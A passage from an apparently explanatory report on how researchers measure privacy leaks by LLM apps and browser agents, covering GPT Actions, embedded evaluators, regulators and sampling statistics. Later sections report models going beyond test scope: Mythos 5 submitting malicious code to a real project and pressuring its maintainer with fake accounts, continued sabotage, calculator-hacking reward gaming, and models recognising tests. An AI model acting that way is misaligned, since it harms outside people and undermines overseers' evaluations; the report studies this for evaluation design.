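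Wu, Jaff and colleagues collected 119,274 GPTs and their 4,592 Actions in May 2024 for *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2025). Only 4.6% of the GPTs had any Actions, and most of those Actions came from developers other than the GPT's own. Developers describe the same data in many ways, such as "city, state (Required)" in one specification and the name of a municipality, in French, in another. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the descriptions into 145 types of data, and human reviewers judged about 92% of a random sample correct.

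Half of the Actions requested at least five types of data, and a fifth requested ten or more. Among GPTs with Actions, 9.1% had one that requested security credentials, which OpenAI prohibits. Most of these requests were for the keys that programs use to log in to services. Only 0.7% of the GPTs had an Action that requested a password.

These figures describe the data requested, which can be more or less than the data sent. The model may leave a field empty because the subject never comes up, and a field labelled "search query" can carry anything the user has typed. When Wu and colleagues tried a recipe GPT, its recipe service received the available ingredients and dietary preferences, while an advertising Action in the same GPT received the user's entire request, including details about health.

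Third parties may therefore receive more or less than a count of requested types suggests. Unlike the code search in the phone study, a specification with a free-text field sets no upper limit on what they receive. The specification also doesn't show what the recipient does with the data. Two of the Actions could load further Actions that weren't in the GPT's own description.

The researchers then had a language model compare each request with the Action's privacy policy. They report that only 5.8% of Actions disclosed all the data they asked for, even counting policies that mention the data only in broad terms. The figure is probably too low. In a check of 625 data items, the model found 98.8% of the undisclosed ones, but its accuracy of 87.4% and precision of 86.6% imply that it also wrongly flagged roughly half of the disclosed ones as undisclosed. At that rate, if the errors were independent,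 an Action that disclosed all five types of data it asked for would avoid a false flag only about 4% of the time.

Poor disclosure was still common, and some of it was detectable without a language model. Among policies that appeared at least four times for different Actions, 27% were empty and 5.3% were OpenAI's own policy.

Companies also publish the privacy choices they offer. *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a preprint in which researchers at five American universities examined the documented settings of 30 AI products. Of the 29 to which the question applied, 14 documented a way to stop the company selling or sharing data for advertising. These settings don't show whether a company actually shares data or honours a user's choice. The researchers also found that MCP and a protocol for communication between agents have no field for a privacy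 preference. If the patient tells her agent's maker not to share her data, the standard message to the next service has no set place for that refusal.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone with access to a provider's systems could check what the servers send. Two companies began admitting outside evaluators in late 2026, but the evaluators were there to study other questions.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's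 conclusions.

A provider's right to redact can limit what outsiders learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let the evaluators publish their main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The evaluators could disclose this and say whether their findings depended on redacted material, so readers can tell how much is missing but can't check the missing evidence.

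OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes some of the assessors' terms. Transluce staff get six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, selected tests, and transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask them to redact non-public information. They can, however, report which access requests OpenAI refused.

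Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that bars the team from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

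None of the announced assessments covers where customers' data goes. OpenAI's own description, which Mowshowitz also quotes, limits the first phase to alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo Research's question about internal use comes closest to a study of agents in real use, since it concerns what models did while OpenAI's staff were working with them. It could produce evidence about unwanted acts, but the records would not include customers' data, such as a patient's booking.

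An evaluator with the same kind of access could study data flows, for example by counting how often an agent's tool calls sent health information to another company. The evaluator could use automated labels, as Anthropic did in its study of agents' autonomy, to avoid reading customers' sessions, but would first have to negotiate this access with the provider. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

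### What regulators can demand

A regulator doesn't need the company's consent, but it can only do what the law allows. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

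Those powers concern the model more than the service built around it. The Act requires makers of such models to document them and respect copyright, and makers of the most capable models must also manage large-scale risks. If a service sent a patient's diagnosis to an analytics company, a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), would normally apply. National data protection authorities enforce it and can order a company to hand over information about how it handles personal data. Oliveira and colleagues took their findings about chat trackers to these authorities.

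In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate at least some data flows because it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. If a company promised to keep conversations private and then sent them to advertisers, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. A demand for documents isn't a finding that anyone broke the law. The agency also generally keeps what it collects during an investigation confidential, so other researchers may learn nothing unless it brings a case.

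### Asking for one's own data

In some places, the law also lets individuals demand the data a company holds about them. Iqbal and colleagues used Amazon's data request process for customers on behalf of their invented Echo users. They made one request after installing the skills and two after talking to the devices, and Amazon took about 12 days on average to supply the advertising interests it had inferred.

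Amazon's files listed inferred interests for three of the nine users. The fashion user's list included "Fashion" and "Beauty & Personal Care", and the smart home user's included "Home & Kitchen". These files are more direct evidence than the bids because they are Amazon's own record of what it had inferred. After the researchers released an early version of their paper, Amazon updated its help pages to say that it uses Echo interactions to target advertising.

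Amazon's advertising files were incomplete evidence. They listed no interests for the travel user, whose median bid was more than three times the control's. After the last round of requests, Amazon left out the file for five of the ten users, including the health user, for whom it had previously listed interests. Asking again didn't produce the missing files.

Researchers could plant a different diagnosis in each invented patient's portal, then make similar requests to the agent's provider. A planted diagnosis in the reply would show that the provider had kept it, but if one were missing, the provider might have either deleted it or left it out of the reply.

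## How much behaviour does a study miss?

Even when researchers can see everything an agent sends, they see it only in the sessions they run or collect. They cannot list the behaviour they missed, but they can sometimes estimate how much there was. The phone studies are the simplest case.

### A person and a program test the same apps

In December 2016, Reyes and colleagues compared the Monkey, the program that taps at random, with a human tester on 401 apps. Each had ten minutes per app. The person tried to use every button and menu, while the Monkey made one input a second. The Monkey missed 34% of the network flows that the person triggered, and the person missed 20% of those that the Monkey triggered.

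Neither tester found every flow, so these percentages don't directly give the share of all flows that either one found. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, can estimate that share. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

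The Monkey's flows can serve as the second catch. The person also found 80% of them, so if the two testers worked independently, the person found about 80% of all the flows. By the same reasoning, the Monkey found about 66%. The chance that both missed a given flow is then 0.20 × 0.34, or about 7%, so together they found about 93%.

In general, if one tester finds H flows, the other finds M, and B flows are on both lists, the estimated total is

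N = H × M / B

With invented counts that match the percentages (H = 800, M = 660 and B = 528), the total is 1,000 flows, of which the testers saw 932.

This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the testers weren't independent. Many apps send data as soon as they open, which both testers will record, but neither is likely to trigger a flow that requires a purchase or a week of use. Suppose there were 300 such flows in addition to the 1,000. The two lists and the estimate would not change, but the testers would have seen only 72% of the true total. Dependence can also make the estimated total too high. If the person avoided the advertisements that the Monkey tapped blindly, for example, their lists would overlap less. With apps, the flows that both testers miss seem likely to matter more.

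The person missed 9% of the screens that the Monkey reached, less than half the share of flows missed. So opening the same screen doesn't guarantee seeing the same data leave, possibly because a screen can show a different advertisement each time.

### What coverage means for an agent

A patient tester can visit most of an app's screens, but an agent's behaviour depends on many more factors, and a study covers only the ones tested.

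| What varies | How it could change the clinic booking |
|---|---|
| Product | One agent asks before it submits a form, and another doesn't |
| Version | An update adds a new error report that includes page text |
| Task | The patient asks for a repeat prescription instead of an appointment |
| Account history | The patient mentioned her diagnosis in a chat last month |
| Connected tools | The agent can read her email as well as her calendar |
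| Region | The clinic's website loads different trackers in Spain and the United States |
| Repeated run | The agent picks a different menu option for no visible reason |

In the browser agent tests by Ukani and colleagues, almost all the disclosures happened when the user's details were in an earlier chat. A study that used only fresh accounts would have missed almost all of them.

The best evidence on how behaviour changes between versions comes from phone apps. Hashmi, Waheed and colleagues examined 5,240 versions of 268 apps in *Longitudinal Compliance Analysis of Android Applications with Privacy Policies* (2021), by reading their code and by running them with random taps. They counted an average of 2.7 leaks to third parties per version in 2011 and 4.43 in 2016. Of the versions released in 2016, 9.2% had more first-party data collection in breach of the app's privacy policy than the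 previous version, and 2.5% had less. Most updates made no difference on this measure, but a researcher would have had to retest the app to find out which ones did. An agent can change even without an update on the user's machine, because the provider can replace the model on its own servers.

The effect of repeating runs is the easiest to calculate. If an agent discloses a fact in a share p of runs, the chance that the disclosure appears in none of n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a disclosure that happens in one run in ten, that chance is 73% with three runs, 35% with ten and 4% with 30.

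Rules that protect against false alarms make studies miss more behaviour. In the study of agent skills by Chen and colleagues, a skill that resisted attack reached the reviewers only if it showed signs of leaking in at least two of three ordinary runs. A skill that leaked a credential in one ordinary run in ten would meet that threshold about 3% of the time. The rule was sensible because it spared the reviewers many one-off errors, but it made occasional leaks much harder to find than frequent ones.

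Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Running two versions each of eight products on 50 tasks, with three account histories, four sets of tools, two regions and ten repetitions, would take 192,000 sessions. At five minutes per session, one machine would need almost two years, and by then most of the versions would be obsolete.

### Agents and people on the same web pages

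Researchers could avoid some of this work if data about people's browsing also described the tracking that agents trigger. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, 26 participants browsed popular websites with an extension that recorded tracking. The study compared their records with those of automated visitors to the same pages. Two of these visitors were agents running a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with instructions to visit ten pages on each site and dismiss anything that blocked the view. The others were crawlers that followed fixed rules.

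The agents recorded 82% and 87% of the tracking companies that the participants had encountered on the same pages, while the crawlers recorded 58% to 68%. Only 48% to 49% of the companies that the agents recorded appeared in the participants' visits, so a study that used those visits to estimate the agents' contact with trackers would have missed about half of the companies.

The capture-recapture formula doesn't suit these figures because it assumes that both testers sampled the same set of trackers, which they did not. A page can load different trackers for different visitors, so a tracker absent from a participant's record may never have loaded for that participant.

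One reason is that the agents accepted cookies. In a separate crawl of 445 sites, one of the agents clicked to accept cookies 201 times and to reject them once. Within ten seconds of a confirmed cookie choice, the page loaded scripts from an average of 9.2 new outside domains, compared with 1.0 after an ordinary click that opened a page. The researchers didn't record what the participants chose, so they can't say how much of the difference accepting cookies explains.

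The agents also stayed longer on each page, typically more than 20 seconds, compared with five to seven for a participant. When the researchers counted only the tracking companies each agent had recorded within the time the participant spent there, one agent's count fell from 1.71 to 0.95 times the participants' count, and the other's fell from 1.76 to 1.28 times.

Both agents used the same model, and their main crawls without a proxy ran from one location in the United States. Cookie banners are more common in the European Union, where an agent that clicks "accept" to get past one might trigger even more tracking.

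Similar totals can hide large differences in coverage. The researchers also looked for fingerprinting, in which a script identifies a browser by its technical properties. They found it on about 21% of the agents' pages and 20% to 23% of the participants' pages. But scripts requested details of the graphics hardware on at most 0.5% of the agents' pages, compared with 17% to 20% of the participants'. Two techniques based on drawing and sound were more common on the agents' pages.

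The way researchers automate a browser can also reduce coverage. When Playwright, a common automation program, controlled the Chromium browser, websites refused 0.2% of its requests for their first page but 10.4% of those for the next five, so checking only home pages would have missed the problem. Websites did not refuse the agents more often on later pages.

### When a study finds nothing

Suppose researchers run the clinic booking 3,000 times and the agent never discloses the diagnosis to anyone but the clinic. The true rate of such disclosures may still be above zero. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with observing none.

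If an event's true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean runs, researchers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. In a product with a million sessions a day, that would still allow up to about 1,000 disclosures a day.

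Detecting rarer events takes much larger samples. In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) set 0.003% as the lowest rate at which they expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of 0.003% or higher takes about 100,000 conversations with no instance of the misbehaviour.

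The rule assumes that the runs are independent, that the detector catches every event, and that the runs resemble the use researchers apply the result to. Studies of agents can easily break all three assumptions.

Runs of the same task tend to end alike. If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, and whether the agent leaks depends entirely on the task, the researchers really have 30 observations and the limit is 10%. Most cases lie somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task and m is the number of runs per task, the effective sample size is

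n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is only 0.1, the 3,000 runs give as much information as about 275 independent runs, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. Researchers can't estimate ρ from a record with no events, so they have to use something that did happen, such as how often the agent submitted an optional field.

An imperfect detector also raises the limit. If a model judge detects only a fifth of leaks, as the one in *Catching One in Five* did, 3,000 runs without a flag are compatible with a leak rate of about 0.5%, or 5,000 leaks a day in the same product.

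Whether a study's runs resemble real use matters because a behaviour that never appears from one starting point might appear from another. Researchers at AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research and found no unprompted sabotage by any model. In a separate test of whether models would continue a sabotage attempt, Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time. The first result was correct for the situations tested, but it didn't predict what the same model would do once sabotage was under way.

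A study can also miss behaviour by leaving out relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests that should have had no internet access. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August it discovered that the search had left out another set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, which contained a fourth incident. This omission could not have been detected by any calculation based on the 141,000 transcripts.

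Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four is weak evidence that the scan works. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it ran the scan.

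### Destinations not yet seen

Researchers can use the Good-Turing estimate to judge whether their list of recipients is nearly complete. Suppose they have recorded 2,000 connections by an agent, and 40 of these went to servers that appear only once in the record. They would then estimate that about 40/2,000, or 2%, of future connections will go to servers not yet on the list.

To see why, we can remove a random connection from the record and treat it as the next one to arrive. Its destination will not appear among the remaining 1,999 if it was one of the 40 that appeared only once, which happens 2% of the time.

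The estimate covers the share of future connections, not the number of missing recipients or what they would receive. The 2% could go to one analytics company that the agent contacts occasionally or to hundreds of small websites.

The calculation also assumes that each connection is a separate draw from the same mixture. An agent's connections come in bursts, because opening one page can trigger connections to a dozen companies, several times each, so counting by session is safer than counting by connection. Suppose the 2,000 connections came from 100 sessions of 20 connections each, and that, in addition to the 40 servers that appear once, 60 appear several times but only within a single session. The calculation by connection leaves out those 60 and predicts that a new session will make 0.4 connections to unknown servers. Counting by session, 100 servers appeared in exactly one of the 100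 sessions, so the next session should contact about one new server.

Neither count remains valid if the mix of agent behaviour changes. If an update sends error reports to a new company, or if users start asking the agent to book flights, researchers can't predict the new recipients from the old record. The method also needs categories that researchers can tell apart. It works for server names, but there is no agreed way to decide whether two paraphrases of a diagnosis are one disclosure or two.

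### Models that recognise a test

All these estimates assume that an agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Phone apps mostly met this assumption, since the Monkey's taps ran the same code as a child's. A language model may not, because what it reads may contain signs of a test, such as a patient with no past appointments or a shop that requires a password before showing a price.

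Models can often distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked whether each was a test. It scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. A 2025 study that *EvalDetectBench* built on reported scores of up to 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

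These scores may overstate how often an agent would recognise a scripted booking. Most of the tests in the collection were short, exam-style questions, while coding made up a larger share of the real sessions, so the models may partly have been telling kinds of task apart. The researchers also asked the models directly whether a session was a test, and an agent in the middle of a booking gets no such prompt.

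Some models mention, without being asked, that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs designed to detect scheming. Other models may notice a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six models with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six. This shows that the models contain the information, but not that they use it to decide how to behave.

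Tests built from real conversations give a model fewer hints that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. The models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they did in actual use, and far less often than in conventional tests.

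This removes one source of error but leaves others. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming training that had appeared in an earlier model. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the recreated environment and the real one, especially in how tools behaved. Their main data came from ChatGPT and excluded OpenAI's coding agent. Agents depend on tools far more than chat does, so these errors are likely to be larger for agents.

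### The replay of the July incident

In a July 2026 security test, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, and the model treated real people as part of the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, with internet access deliberately on and the usual safeguards off. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that nobody came to harm.

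The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", so one explanation was that it attacked them only because it took them for characters in an exercise. AISI said in its first account of the incident that the evidence on this was mixed.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the explanation by replaying the session. They stopped it just before the model submitted the malicious code and condensed the history into a summary, as harnesses do in long sessions. They then added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model continued for up to 50 turns, and another program simulated replies from the outside world so that nothing reached the internet.

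After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when the researchers asked it separately, that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. But it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack had much more effect, although the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Contrary evidence didn't reduce the attacks, as it should have if they had depended on the evidence that the maintainer was fictional. This makes it hard to dismiss the original behaviour as harmless play in an imaginary world. But the replay doesn't establish what the model took to be true. Mythos 5 sometimes kept writing that the maintainer was simulated after the summary had contradicted this, and Järviniemi and colleagues think it was reasoning towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task. The replay was itself a simulation,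 which could have influenced the result.

The same researchers built 100 simulated security challenges and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and three later Claude models in 1% or less. The later Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of its runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the drop comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

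### Which way recognition biases a scripted run

The direction of the error depends on what the agent believes about its situation. An agent that suspects it is being checked may behave better than usual, and the study will then report too few leaks and unwanted acts. The study will report too many if the agent takes less care because it has concluded that the people and systems around it are imaginary. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% could be too high for this reason.

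A scripted clinic booking could make an agent seem more or less careful with private information than it is in real use. An agent that recognises a privacy test may leave the diagnosis out of the form, while one that decides the patient is invented may see no reason to protect her privacy. The two effects could also cancel out, making the measured rate correct by chance. Researchers can look for either suspicion in the agent's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

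Low rates are therefore least reassuring when they come from models that often suspect a test of conduct. High rates are harder to dismiss, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat unwanted behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated. One reason is that some models also write this in real use, where an agent that mistakes a real patient for an invented one would disclose a real diagnosis.

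## How should a field study of agents be designed?

A field study can combine scripted runs with records of real sessions and use each to check the other. Scripted runs can mislead because an agent may recognise a test, and session records can mislead because they contain leaks that the detector missed. Suppose researchers want to know how often consumer browser agents send a user's health information to a party that the task doesn't need. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* reports that Perplexity's Comet copied users' conversation histories into other companies' search boxes in a September 2025 test. The test shows that a deployed product has done something of this kind, but not how often it happens to customers.

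### What to settle before collecting data

The unit that researchers count can greatly change the result. In *Exposed*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) studied the web browsing of a panel of Americans. Scripts that log keystrokes appeared on about 4% of the average member's visits, but 85% of members encountered at least one within a month.

For the health question, sessions are a sensible unit, so a session in which an agent clicks on ten products for the same illness counts once. Recording should continue for some time after the agent stops. Bakopoulou, Shuba and Markopoulou (2020), in *Exposures Exposed*, kept recording after they had tested each batch of Android apps and switched off the screen. In their automated tests, 48% of the transmissions of personal data came from apps running in the background.

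Most sessions involve no health information, so the main rate should cover only "health sessions", in which the agent could read something about the user's health on a page, in a message or in its memory. The rate across all sessions is also worth reporting, because it shows how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

The population could be adults in one country who used at least one product from a fixed list in the past month. Help Net Security's *Browser agents don’t always respect your privacy choices* lists the eight agents that Ukani and colleagues tested, but not all of them would belong on the study's list. Browser Use and Amazon Nova Act are mainly tools for developers. ChatGPT Agent is a consumer product, but a recorder on the user's laptop can't capture what happens in its cloud browser, so the study could cover it only with scripted runs on the researchers' own websites.

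The researchers also need a standard for deciding which disclosures count as leaks. Bakopoulou and colleagues call any personal data in outgoing traffic an "exposure", and call it a "leak" if the app doesn't need to send it, if it goes to a third party or if it travels unencrypted. The third-party test doesn't suit agents, because it would count almost every health session as a leak whenever the agent runs on another company's model. The test of need works better if the researchers list in advance which facts each recipient needs for each kind of task. A skin clinic needs to know about the patient's rash but not her antidepressants, and a shop that sells her a moisturiser may need to know about neither. If the researchers wrote the list after seeing the data, they could unintentionally shape the result. Bakopoulou and colleagues asked 220 people whether apps needed the data they sent, and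 a similar group could review the list.

The researchers could report what reaches the model provider and what the trackers on a clinic's page send separately from the main rate. That rate would then cover what the agent typed, attached or revealed by a choice, and what the harness sent to companies other than the harness's maker and the model provider.

### A volunteer panel and scripted runs

*Exposed* is the closest precedent for a study with two arms. Its panel of 1,134 people made more than six million visits in a month. The researchers submitted all 64,074 domains the panel visited to Blacklight, a scanner built by The Markup that visits a website as a new user and looks for tracking. The scans succeeded for 53% of the domains, which accounted for 76% of the visits. Because Blacklight visits as a new user, it can't detect what a site sends about someone who has logged in. Researchers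 who study agents should therefore replay whole tasks, with the user's account history, instead of just visiting the same sites.

In the panel arm, volunteers install a recorder. *GESIS Surf* (Ramirez, Mangold and Stier, 2026) describes a browser extension that more than 1,000 people have used over more than two years. It saves clicks, scrolling and a copy of each page as the person saw it. For an agent, that copy would include the menu options it didn't choose. An agent study would also have to record outgoing requests and the harness's log so that researchers can separate the agent's clicks from the user's.

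The recorder has to detect health information without sending it to the researchers. Volunteers could type their conditions and medicines into a list that stays on the laptop. The recorder would search for those words, and a small language model on the same machine would look for paraphrases and for choices that reveal health information. Only a short record would leave the laptop, listing the product, the kind of task, the recipient, the type of information and whether the recipient needed it.

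In the scripted arm, the researchers replay the panel's common tasks. For example, if several volunteers had an agent book a specialist while their patient portal was open, a script repeats that task for an invented patient with a similar account history and the same connected tools. The researchers run each script many times with each of two diagnoses and with none. They record the runs with the volunteers' recorder, a proxy and full logs. Because they planted the diagnosis, they can see which disclosures the recorder missed and whether the diagnosis changed the agent's choices.

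The panel corrects the scripted runs by showing how common each task is. The figures here are invented.

| Kind of task | Share of the panel's health sessions | Leak rate in scripted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Booking an appointment | 20% | 30% |
| Buying a health product | 30% | 12% |
| Looking up information | 50% | 4% |

The simple average of the three leak rates is 15.3%, and the average weighted by how often people set each task is 11.6%. If the panel's records also show a rate of about 12%, the results of the two arms support each other. If they show 25%, the scripts probably lack something that real users have, such as years of email, or the agents recognised the tests and behaved better. The researchers could then give the invented patients longer histories and see whether the gap closes.

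### Estimating what the recorder misses

A detector's accuracy may differ between the two arms of the study. *PrivacyProxy* (Srivastava, Bhuwalka and colleagues, 2017) presented a detector for personal identifiers in phone traffic that had an F1 score of 0.759 in a controlled experiment with 500 apps and 0.885 in a field deployment that covered 191. A field study of agents therefore needs hand-labelled sessions from the panel, as well as the planted diagnoses, to measure the detector's accuracy in both arms.

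Suppose the panel produces 10,000 sessions, of which 1,000 are health sessions, and the recorder flags 120 of those. People read all 120 and confirm 90 leaks. They also read a random half of the 880 unflagged health sessions and find 15 more, so all 880 probably contain about 30. That makes about 120 leaks, or 12% of health sessions and 1.2% of all sessions. The recorder caught 90 of these 120 leaks, a sensitivity of 75%. Because people read only half of the unflagged health sessions, the number of missed leaks could be from about 20 to 40.

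In a larger study, a language model would have to label most of the sessions, and researchers would apply the correction for a judge's errors. Baumann and colleagues compared several models and several wordings of the instructions against experts' labels, then used the combination that did best. Researchers who choose a judge this way should measure its errors on labels they didn't use to choose it, because the best score in such a comparison is usually due in part to luck.

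Researchers need a volunteer's permission to read a session, and volunteers may release only harmless sessions. The researchers should draw the sample first, then ask for those sessions and report how many people refused. A volunteer who won't release a session might still label it on their own laptop.

### How many people and how many sessions

Ten thousand sessions from 200 people contain less information than 10,000 sessions from 10,000 people. One person tends to use the same product, with the same settings and the same illness, so their sessions tend to turn out alike. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, a term that the statistician Leslie Kish coined in 1965. The UN Statistics Division defines it as the variance of an estimate under the actual design, divided by its variance in a simple random sample of the same size. For clustered sessions, as PlasmoGenEpi's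 *The Design Effect* explains, it is the same divisor as for repeated runs of one task, with m now the number of sessions per person and r the correlation between two sessions from the same person:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

With 50 sessions per person and r = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 10,000 sessions therefore give about as precise an estimate as 10,000 / 5.9, or about 1,700, independent ones. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.2% leak rate across all sessions is about 0.7% to 1.7%. Ignoring the clustering would give 1.0% to 1.4%.

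Recruiting more people helps far more than recording each person for longer.

| People | Sessions per person | Total sessions | Effective sessions (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | about 1,700 |
| 200 | 500 | 100,000 | about 1,960 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | about 5,260 |

The main rate comes from only 1,000 health sessions, an average of five per person. If everyone contributed five, the design effect would be 1.4 and the effective sample size would be about 710, so the interval around a rate of 12% would run from about 10% to 14%.

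The UN Statistics Division notes that the design effect differs between estimates from the same survey. A harness fault that sends page text to an analytics company might affect every session for every user of that version, whereas an agent's choice from a menu may vary from one session to the next. A pilot study can give a rough value of r for each.

People also differ in how much they use an agent. If half the panel contributes 10 sessions each and the other half 90, the average is still 50, but the heavy users supply 90% of the sessions. Researchers can approximately correct for this by replacing m in the formula with the sum of the squared session counts divided by the sum of the counts, which is 82. The design effect then rises to 9.1 and the effective sample falls to about 1,100. SWE-chat is an extreme case: about 16% of its sessions come from a single repository, which belongs to the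 company that makes the logging tool. Researchers can limit the problem by capping the number of sessions they analyse per person and choosing those sessions at random.

### Who volunteers

Few people agree to this kind of recording. *Non-participation in smartphone data collection using research apps* (2022) reports that 14.5% of the 4,293 German survey panel members invited to install a recording app did so, and 10.8% provided every type of data at least once. Breslin (2024) found that such studies appeal less to people with greater security concerns. These people may also give an agent less access to their email and medical records, so a volunteer panel could overstate the leak rate. But people with a stigmatised illness may also stay away, and leaving them out could understate the rate because their sessions may contain the most private information.

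Weighting can correct for measured differences between the panel and the population. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the panel. Suppose 60% of the panel's health sessions come from people who have connected their email to the agent, compared with 30% among all users. Sessions from the connected group get a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and the others get 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. If agents leak in 16% of the connected group's sessions and 6% of the others, the raw rate is 12% and the weighted rate is 9%.

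Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size. Kish's full formula multiplies the clustering factor by n × Σw² / (Σw)², where w is the weight of each of the n sessions. In the example, this factor is 1.375, which reduces the 710 effective sessions to about 520. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, gave the formula a theoretical basis and found that it tends to be conservative.

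The weighted rate is right only if the volunteers who connected their email resemble the other users who connected theirs. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) gives reason to doubt this. It reports that one adjustment strategy removed only about 30% of the bias in samples of online volunteers, and that the choice of weighting variables mattered more than the statistical method. For this study, age and education are probably less useful variables than the product someone uses, the accounts they have connected and whether they have a long-term illness. The researchers would need reliable population figures for those last three, from a random-sample survey or from the providers.

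Volunteers may also change their behaviour because they know someone is recording it. *GESIS Surf* has a private mode that suspends recording for 15 minutes, and people might switch it on just before a medical task. According to GESIS, the German research institute that runs the panel, the system still logs that a visit took place. An agent recorder could likewise count the sessions it didn't record, so researchers know how many are missing. Other sessions leave no trace at all, because tracking panels often miss some of the devices and browsers a person uses. *Uncovering digital trace data biases* (Bosch Jover, Sturgis and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem tracking undercoverage.

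GESIS pays €5 for installing the extension and €5 for each month with at least 15 active days. If an agent study paid people for using their agent, some would invent tasks for it. Paying them to keep the recorder installed avoids this.

### Keeping versions comparable

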